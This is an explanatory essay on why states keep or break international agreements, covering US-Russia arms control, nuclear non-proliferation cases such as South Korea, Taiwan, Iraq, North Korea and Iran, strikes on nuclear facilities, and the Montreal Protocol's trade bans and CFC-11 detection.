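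The two governments agreed in February to restore high-level contact between their militaries, and the Kremlin said there was an understanding that arms talks should start as soon as possible. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *How the American "better" became the enemy of the good* (2026), quoted a source as saying that there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. By late September Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov was complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

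In November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration would not force anyone to comply.

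### Did the treaties change anything?

Sceptics think that arms treaties mostly record limits that suited both sides anyway. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, defends a version of this view in a paper that cites Colin Gray's *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992). NIPP (2026) argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also argues that Washington is so anxious to protect the arms control process that it avoids confronting violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

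Some of the record supports the sceptics. SALT II left room for large increases in nuclear weapons. Russia also stayed close to New START's limits after it stopped letting the United States check its compliance, which suggests that the limits required little sacrifice.

But a state can want a limit and still be unwilling to observe it alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement that lets each side check on the other can then change what both sides do without changing their preferences. SALT I may be an example, since the superpowers did not agree to a freeze in 1964 but reached a deal once satellites could monitor it. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States in 1964 and a freeze would have locked in its inferiority.

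The INF Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar are harder for the sceptics to explain. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and the United States more than 800. The Soviet government had spent years deploying many of the missiles it gave up, and in return the United States removed missiles from Europe. The Soviet government also tore down the Krasnoyarsk radar, an expensive installation it had chosen to build. Gorbachev's wish for better relations explains much of this, but without the ABM Treaty the radar would not have been a violation for him to correct.

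The years after February 2026, with no treaty in force, may provide a better test of whether the limit mattered. If both arsenals stay near 1,550 deployed warheads, the sceptics will have a stronger case that it changed little. If the arsenals grow, the treaty will seem to have held them back, although the United States might also be adding warheads because of China. Without data exchanges and inspections, each government will also find it harder to know how many warheads the other has deployed.

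## What kept most other states from building nuclear weapons?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that by the 1970s there might be 15, 20 or 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Today there are nine. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) permits five of them to have the weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left.

Reciprocity helped keep Washington and Moscow within their limits, but it cannot explain why most other states did not build nuclear weapons. Sweden considered building a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, and its neighbours could hardly have punished it by building bombs of their own. The NPT prescribes no penalties, so any consequences a state faced for building a bomb had to come from outside the treaty, and many of them came from the United States.

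### The bargain and the means around it

NPT members without nuclear weapons agree not to build them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five nuclear-armed members to pursue disarmament. They also get their neighbours' promise not to build the bomb, which probably matters more to many governments. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

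The United States wanted to deny the bomb to its friends as well as its enemies. Andrew Coe, in a book review in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, explains this with an argument he developed with Jane Vaynman. If the United States had let its allies build bombs, the Soviet Union would have let its own allies do the same. Neither superpower would have gained much advantage, and both would have lost influence over the newly armed states, so they did better by working together to stop everyone.

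Safeguards are essentially bookkeeping. A state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the records, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody moves it between visits. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, as enough for one bomb. It aims to discover the loss of fresh material of this kind within about a month, because a prepared state might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon.

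If a state's nuclear material accounts do not balance, the inspectors report to the IAEA's board, which has 35 member states. The board can declare the state in non-compliance and refer it to the UN Security Council.

The board uses this power selectively. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium and separated some plutonium. The board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case. In 2006 it referred Iran, whose secret work was far more extensive. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments also look at which other treaties a violator has joined, to estimate whether punishment would work and how much the violation is likely to harm them.

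Supplier controls make the material for a bomb harder to produce. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to sell listed equipment only under safeguards and to be especially cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. These controls mostly delay weapons programs. Pakistan got around them with centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

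*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb. Civilian nuclear help gives states materials and expertise that they could use for weapons, as India's test suggests. But energy programmes also attract monitoring that can expose weapons work, and they make a country more vulnerable to sanctions. A government that relies on foreign reactor fuel, for example, could face power cuts if its suppliers stopped deliveries. In the terms used earlier, a civilian programme raises both *p*, the chance of detection, and *L*, the loss from getting caught.

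### Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan

The United States had the most influence over countries it protected. Bell (2023) mentions West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan as countries that Washington coerced or persuaded to give up their nuclear programmes. A security guarantee reduces *G*, the gain from building a bomb, because the protector's weapons already deter attack. It also raises *L*, because the protector can threaten to withdraw the guarantee.

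South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme after it came to doubt the American guarantee. The United States withdrew about 20,000 troops in 1971, and President Park Chung-hee started the programme in secret soon afterwards. He arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France to obtain plutonium. In 1975 American officials warned him that he was endangering a loan for South Korea's next nuclear power station and, more importantly, the alliance. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976. When President Carter announced the next year that he would withdraw American ground troops, South Koreans again discussed building a bomb. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979.

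Taiwan started its programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada, similar to the one India had used, and began work on separating plutonium. In 1976 and 1977 the United States threatened to end nuclear cooperation, on which Taiwan's power stations depended, and Taiwan promised to stop. A decade later it was secretly building another small separation facility. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist in the programme who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States in January 1988. The United States then made Taiwan shut down the reactor and dismantle the new facility.

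Neither government gave up for good the first time, so the United States had to keep watching. In Taiwan, the decisive evidence came from a spy rather than from safeguards. But in both cases the United States was threatening to withdraw something the government badly needed, so once it discovered the work, it had a good chance of stopping it.

### The sanctions that nobody sees

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) finds that the threat of US sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat more credible. Over the same period, sanctions have failed to stop programmes already under way. The paper argues that looking only at the countries the United States sanctioned is therefore misleading, because it makes sanctions seem much less effective than they are.

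The reason is a selection effect like the one in the story of the orchestras. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb. Fifteen depend on American trade or protection, and the threat of sanctions deters them. The other five depend little on the United States and go ahead. Washington sanctions all five, and one gives up. The success rate of imposed sanctions is then only 20 percent, although the threat and the sanctions together stopped 16 of the 20 governments.

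Miller tested the argument on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using his own dataset of American sanctions over nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. As the theory predicts, only inward-looking governments with few ties to the United States pursued the bomb after the late 1970s. His doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014), adds that although sanctions usually come too late, they can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of them.

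Nobody can observe a programme that a government decided not to start, which weakens the evidence. In the review roundtable, Julia Macdonald points out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared in the 1970s, at about the same time as the sanctions laws, so their effects are hard to separate. Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part but still finds the evidence for sanctions convincing. Countries that depend on the United States also often have its protection, which gives them less need of a bomb. If they stay non-nuclear, it is hard to tell how much is due to the threat of sanctions and how much to the protection.

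A threat also works only while the United States is willing to carry it out. In 1979 the United States cut aid to Pakistan over Pakistan's enrichment programme. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help and resumed aid on a much larger scale, and Pakistan continued the programme.

A government must also believe that complying will leave it better off. Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and substantial, and putting non-proliferation ahead of other disputes with the same country. Libya's experience is discouraging. The country gave up its weapons programme in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West, and eight years later Western air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi.

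If American pressure matters so much, the nonproliferation system may not survive a decline in American power. Amadae, Miller and colleagues discuss a book that makes this case, arguing that American leadership has done much to keep the number of nuclear states in single digits.

### Iraq and North Korea

Safeguards failed in Iraq because they covered only what Iraq declared. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared material in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings at the centre and elsewhere. Details of the secret programme emerged only after the 1991 Gulf War, according to Chatham House's *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (2024). Inspectors may have had a high chance of detecting a diversion of declared fuel, but they had almost no chance of detecting a separate,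 hidden programme.

In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges. Inspectors can visit undeclared locations at short notice and take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol is voluntary, and a state planning to cheat has the most reason to refuse it.

In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors caught the problem early. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Their samples suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

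The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* quotes Defense Secretary William Perry as later saying that he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". Instead, the United States signed the Agreed Framework in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared in January 2003 that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed only one more day to take effect, and tested a bomb in 2006.

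Other governments knew what North Korea was doing but could not impose losses large enough to make it stop, so better detection would not have solved this problem. North Korea traded very little with the United States. China supplied much of its food and fuel but did not want to risk the collapse of a neighbouring government. A war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. The North Korean government seems to have regarded the bomb as a guarantee of its survival.

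### Iran and the snapback

Iran remained a member of the NPT, but it concealed enrichment work that came to light in 2002. After the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the council imposed several rounds of sanctions. In 2015 Iran made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return for relief from sanctions, it agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent uranium-235, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and to keep only a small stockpile. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

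The negotiators also made sure that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. Restoring sanctions normally takes a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under the deal's "snapback" provision, if any one of the participating governments complained, the sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so Britain alone could restore the sanctions even if Russia and China objected.

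The 2015 Iran nuclear deal collapsed because President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. In 2020 the United States tried to use the deal's snapback provision to restore UN sanctions, but most Security Council members replied that it had given up the right to do so by leaving. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned in late September.

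The UN sanctions restored by the snapback added little, because American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage. A penalty that a state is already suffering gives it no further reason to comply. Russia and China also refused to recognise the restored sanctions. The snapback prevented a veto from blocking the sanctions, but it could not make governments enforce them.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board declared Iran in non-compliance, and the next day Israel began 12 days of air strikes, which the United States joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran then stopped inspectors from visiting the damaged sites. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again.

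The heaviest fighting ended in April, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum with broad principles for ending the war (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said inspections would go ahead. But an Iranian diplomat said they would have to wait for a final deal (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal*, 2026). In September the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). UN sanctions had already returned, so it is hard to see what a referral could add without Russian and Chinese support.

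By November 2026 inspectors still could not say where 440.9 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium was, or whether Iran had diverted any of it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The uranium is enriched to 60 percent, so it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure. Iran would probably have to enrich it further, but more than nine tenths of the work of turning natural uranium into weapons-grade material is already done, and a fairly small hidden plant could do the rest. The IAEA was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged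 Bushehr power station.

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). This may be an excuse, but it is also a version of Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections can expose a state to attack. For example, an inspector's report on the uranium's location would help anyone planning to bomb it.

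Iran also divided the NPT's members at their review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on Iran. Negotiators had already deleted a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and all mention of North Korea's nuclear programme from the draft, according to *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026). Six months later the members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, as Khotcholava (2026) wrote in *The fault lines that persist six months on*. The treaty still binds its members, but they are unlikely to agree on penalties for a violation if they cannot agree to name it.

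### Does bombing a nuclear programme work?

A government that doubts sanctions will work may try to destroy the programme instead. Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States did not bomb some Iraqi facilities because it did not know about them.

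The peacetime finding rests on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. One destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the other destroyed a reactor in Syria in September 2007. Fuhrmann and Kreps think these strikes had some success because each country had concentrated its programme in one place. Bombing can also frighten off suppliers. France, for example, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the Osirak raid.

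Scholars disagree about whether the raid on Osirak succeeded. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that without it Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq substantially, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. The reactor was also under safeguards.

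Braut-Hegghammer (2011) goes further in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluding from new Iraqi sources that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. She described Iraq's earlier pursuit of a weapon as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by USC Dornsife). The raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability.

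This is compatible with some delay, because a strike can increase both the work a country has left and the effort it puts in. Suppose a country is ten years from a bomb at its current pace. An attack adds five years of work, but the country's leaders respond by doubling their effort, so they need seven and a half years. An analyst who looked only at the damage would count a five-year delay, even though the bomb is now two and a half years closer. Nobody can know how hard Saddam would have tried if Israel had left the reactor alone, so the Iraqi case will probably remain disputed.

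Syria is better evidence that military strikes can work. It built a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help and never declared it to the IAEA. After Israel bombed the reactor, Syria bulldozed the remains, and few governments condemned the raid. There is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt its programme, though the civil war that began in 2011 may also explain why.

In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer offers an explanation for such differences. After an attack, a country with little nuclear industry may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that can already produce its own bomb material can rebuild faster and has more invested in the programme, and the attack may convince its leaders that they need a deterrent. She expected an attack on Iran to speed up its pursuit of a weapon, unless Iran was also offered incentives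 to abstain.

If she is right, early attacks work best, and Kreps and Fuhrmann's cases suggest the same. But early attacks are also the hardest to justify under international law, and they come when the attacker is least likely to know whether the other government intends to build a bomb. If Braut-Hegghammer's account is correct, Israel attacked Osirak to stop a weapons programme that did not yet exist.

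Iran in 2025 met few of the conditions for a successful attack on its nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann and Kreps had warned in 2012 that Iran had dispersed its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild without much foreign help. They also thought an attack unlikely, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in 2024, when they exchanged missile and air strikes.

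The strikes reduced Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb since. But before June 2025 the IAEA had been inspecting sites in Iran almost daily. If a breakout would then have taken three months, and inspectors would have discovered it after one month on average, the timing model described earlier gives them a 95 percent chance of discovering it in time. If the strikes lengthened the breakout time to a year, but outsiders without inspectors would need two years on average to discover the work, the chance falls to 39 percent. The true figures are unknown, and the United States and Israel also have spies and satellites. Still, a strike that sets back a programme can leave other governments less able to stop it if it resumes.

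## How did the Montreal Protocol make staying out cost more than joining?

The United States used economic pressure to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons, but nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty required it to. The Montreal Protocol has economic pressure built in, because it bans members from trading in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stay out. Every country has now joined.

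The ozone layer, a thin band of gas 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam, would drift upwards and destroy the layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which became known as the ozone hole. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so a country could benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own.

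### How the treaty works

The treaty began with modest cuts and became stricter. In 1987 its members agreed to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve both by 1998. In 1990 they decided to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. If the treaty had limited only production, members could have closed their factories and bought CFCs from countries outside it. Economists call this shift of production to non-members "leakage". Barrett argues that limiting consumption as well reduced leakage and so made countries more willing to join.

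The protocol's trade measures targeted non-members. The 1987 text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. From 1993, it also barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members. Other members could still export them, but could no longer subtract those exports from their consumption, so each tonne sold to a non-member counted against their own allowance. In 1990, the members extended the export ban to all members.

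The protocol also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. The negotiators had planned to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but experts judged this unfeasible. An outsider could escape the bans if it reported its data and the members agreed that it was observing the limits.

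Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years, but they had to reach the same end point. This was a large concession, because China and India had about 1.9 billion people between them in 1987 and could have used 570,000 tonnes a year at that rate, roughly half of world use in 1986.

In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, such as replacing equipment in a refrigerator factory. By July 2007 rich countries had paid in $2.27 billion. The Fund gave developing countries a reason to join. There was also a fairness argument for it, because rich countries had caused most of the damage, as Sunstein points out in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*.

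Members can also tighten the treaty without negotiating a new one. If they can't reach consensus on changing the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, they can adjust it by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing members. The adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it.

Adding a new chemical to the treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But under the Ozone Secretariat's current text of the trade rules, a country that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical. A country that rejects an amendment can therefore lose its trade in the chemicals the amendment covers.

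### Why countries joined

Some rich countries would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them. As evidence, Barrett cites a 1988 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that the 1987 cuts would cost the United States $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. The agency put the benefit to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at $3,575 billion if other countries made the cuts too and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone.

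These benefits are spread over several generations and depend heavily on the value the agency placed on a life. But even if the agency had overstated them fiftyfold, they would still have exceeded the cost of acting alone. Cutting its own emissions was therefore the United States' best choice whatever other countries did, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma over those emissions. It still had a strong reason to bring other countries in, because acting alone would have forfeited about three fifths of the benefit.

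Many poorer countries, by contrast, used few CFCs but expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators, and they had more urgent uses for their money. Barrett's explanation of why they joined depends on a tipping point.

Suppose joining costs a country 10, because it has to replace its CFCs, and each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 1. With four members, staying out costs 4, so a country is better off outside. With ten, the two costs are equal, and with eleven, staying out costs 11, so joining is cheaper. Each new member then raises the cost for the countries still outside, until all have joined.

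Below that point, countries do better by staying out. If only four have joined, a fifth has no reason to follow, so the treaty needs a first group with its own reasons to join. The rich countries that gained from cutting even if no one else did could form that group. The Multilateral Fund made the group easier to assemble. If it pays 6 of the 10, joining becomes the better choice once there are more than four members.

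The example slightly overstates the incentive to join, because a country that joins also gives up trade with those still outside. Suppose there are 30 countries and trade with each is worth 1. The eleventh country to join would lose 19 in trade with the remaining outsiders and spend 10 replacing its CFCs, for a total of 29. If it stayed out, it would lose only the 10 in trade with members. On these assumptions, a country does better by joining only when at least 20 others are already members.

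The size of the members' markets matters more in practice than their number. The Montreal Protocol could not enter into force until at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances had ratified it. The trade bans therefore closed most of the world market to outsiders from the start.

Trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, but Barrett thinks the threat to stop trading was believable because the bans protected members from leakage, which gave them a reason to enforce the bans. If members had kept buying from outsiders, CFC production would have moved abroad, which would have undone part of the cut and taken business from members. He doubts that a broad trade ban would work as well for a climate treaty, because it would have to cover a large part of world trade, and threats generally become less believable as they become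 more severe.

The members did not have to impose the bans, because the countries that the bans might have hurt joined the protocol. The effect of the bans is therefore hard to measure, as was the effect of the nuclear sanctions that Miller studied.

The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the Fund. India at first refused to join and planned to expand its production and use of CFCs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the Fund had been set up. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and appliances, also joined in 1992. By then both the bans and the Fund were in place, though the Fund probably mattered more to India and the bans more to South Korea.

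### Russia misses a deadline

In 1987 the negotiators put off deciding what to do about violations. By the time the members agreed on a procedure in 1992, most of the commitments were already in place, and countries that feared strong enforcement would accept only a mild procedure. A ten-member committee hears complaints, and a country can also report itself. The committee recommends a response to the full membership, which can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member.

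The first serious test came in 1995, when Russia, Belarus and Ukraine announced that they would miss the 1996 deadline for eliminating CFCs. They counted as industrialised countries, so they did not get the ten-year delay and could not get money from the Multilateral Fund. Their economies had also collapsed.

That December the members made international aid to Russia conditional on regular reports and progress with its phase-out. They also allowed Russia to export the controlled chemicals only to a few other former Soviet states. Russia objected to the export restriction but began to provide the data. The aid came from the Global Environment Facility, an international environmental fund, which waited for the committee's approval before paying. Donors later paid Russia to close its CFC factories, and production stopped in December 2000, about five years late.

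The managerial school partly explains this case, since Russia lacked the means to comply and punishment alone would not have paid for new equipment. But the aid had conditions, and the export restriction was a penalty. Zaelke and Higdon argue more generally in *The Role of Compliance in the Rule of Law* that deterrence and assistance improve compliance most in combination. Downs's worry that aid rewards violators applies here, although few other industrialised countries could plausibly have claimed the same hardship.

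The different deadlines for rich and poor countries also created a black market. In the 1990s developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and smugglers sold them in the United States and Europe, where legal supplies were running out. In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for imports and exports. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the members discussed stronger measures against illegal trade at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026 but could not agree on any.

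### The missing CFC-11

The most serious known breach since then involved CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Members reported almost no production after 2006. Old foam still leaked the gas, but scientists expected those emissions to decline gradually.

Montzka and colleagues (2018) found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They concluded that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, and that someone was probably making the gas in secret.

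Scientists can infer extra emissions when the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere falls more slowly than expected. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5.2 million tonnes and sunlight destroys about 100,000 tonnes a year. If old products leak 55,000 tonnes, the total falls by 45,000. If secret production adds another 13,000, the total falls by only 32,000. Changes in air circulation also affect the measurements, and Montzka's team estimated that the true increase in emissions could have been as little as half the inferred amount.

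Global measurements could not show which country was responsible for the rise in CFC-11 emissions. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) used stations in South Korea and Japan that often receive air from eastern China. By comparing spikes in CFC-11 with wind patterns, they estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not locate the rest because most other industrial regions have few stations monitoring them.

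In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC production. But in 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, identified 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 in foam, largely because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government inspected foam manufacturers, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted offenders, but said the illegal production it had found was too small to explain the scientists' figures. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China fell too. The other members never formally declared China in breach.

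It is hard to say how much of this was due to the treaty's penalties. The offenders seem to have been companies rather than the Chinese government, which had little to gain from protecting them and could have damaged its reputation by doing so. Other governments therefore only needed to show China that it had a problem. Their task would have been much harder if the Chinese government itself had wanted the CFC-11.

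The case also shows that late detection can still be useful under an environmental treaty. The first paper about the rise in CFC-11 emissions appeared nearly six years after the rise began. A state that hid a nuclear weapons programme for that long might well have a bomb by the end. The illegal CFC-11 delayed the recovery of the ozone layer somewhat, but it gave nobody the power to resist a response.

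### New chemicals and fewer monitoring stations

The members have since extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires members to cut them by 80 to 85 percent, by 2036 in developed countries and between 2045 and 2047 in developing ones.

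By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Almost all had met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The ban on HFC trade with countries that have not ratified will not start until 2033. Most members therefore ratified long before the ban could hurt them, perhaps because they expected it or because they wanted the HFC cuts and the aid.

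The aid is now shrinking. In Kigali the members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, down from $965 million in the previous three-year budget. Only $360 million of the new budget is new money. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency had estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.692 billion. The smaller budget is unlikely to make countries leave the treaty, since they would lose trade, but it may cause more of them to miss their targets.

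Scientists have again measured more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reports can explain. HFC-23 is an especially potent gas that factories produce as a by-product of making refrigerant. In 2026 the members asked for more scientific analysis of the unexplained HFC-23 and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily. Aid has distorted the refrigerant market before. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could buy credits for cuts made in poorer ones, and Barrett cites a finding that factories could earn almost twice as much from HFC-23 credits as from selling refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant so that they could destroy the by-product.

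They could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations in regions that have few. The existing network is also shrinking, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Rigby's team could trace emissions to eastern China because there were stations downwind. Illegal production in a region without such stations would be much harder to find.

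The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. In 2022, the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The panel's next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

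The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of compliance because it depends so much on the weather. The 2025 hole was among the smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. According to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), a NASA scientist estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much ozone-depleting gas as it did in 2000.

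Some of the delay in the ozone layer's recovery comes from emissions that the treaty allows, so perfect compliance would not prevent it. The treaty's limits do not cover chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that this use would decline and that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) contradicts both assumptions. Such use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these emissions could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

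### Did cheap substitutes do the work?

Sceptics attribute the treaty's success to luck. CFCs were fairly cheap to replace, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, publicly backed international limits in 1986, before the treaty existed. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, called the case "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". Barrett himself accepts that the starting conditions were unusually favourable.

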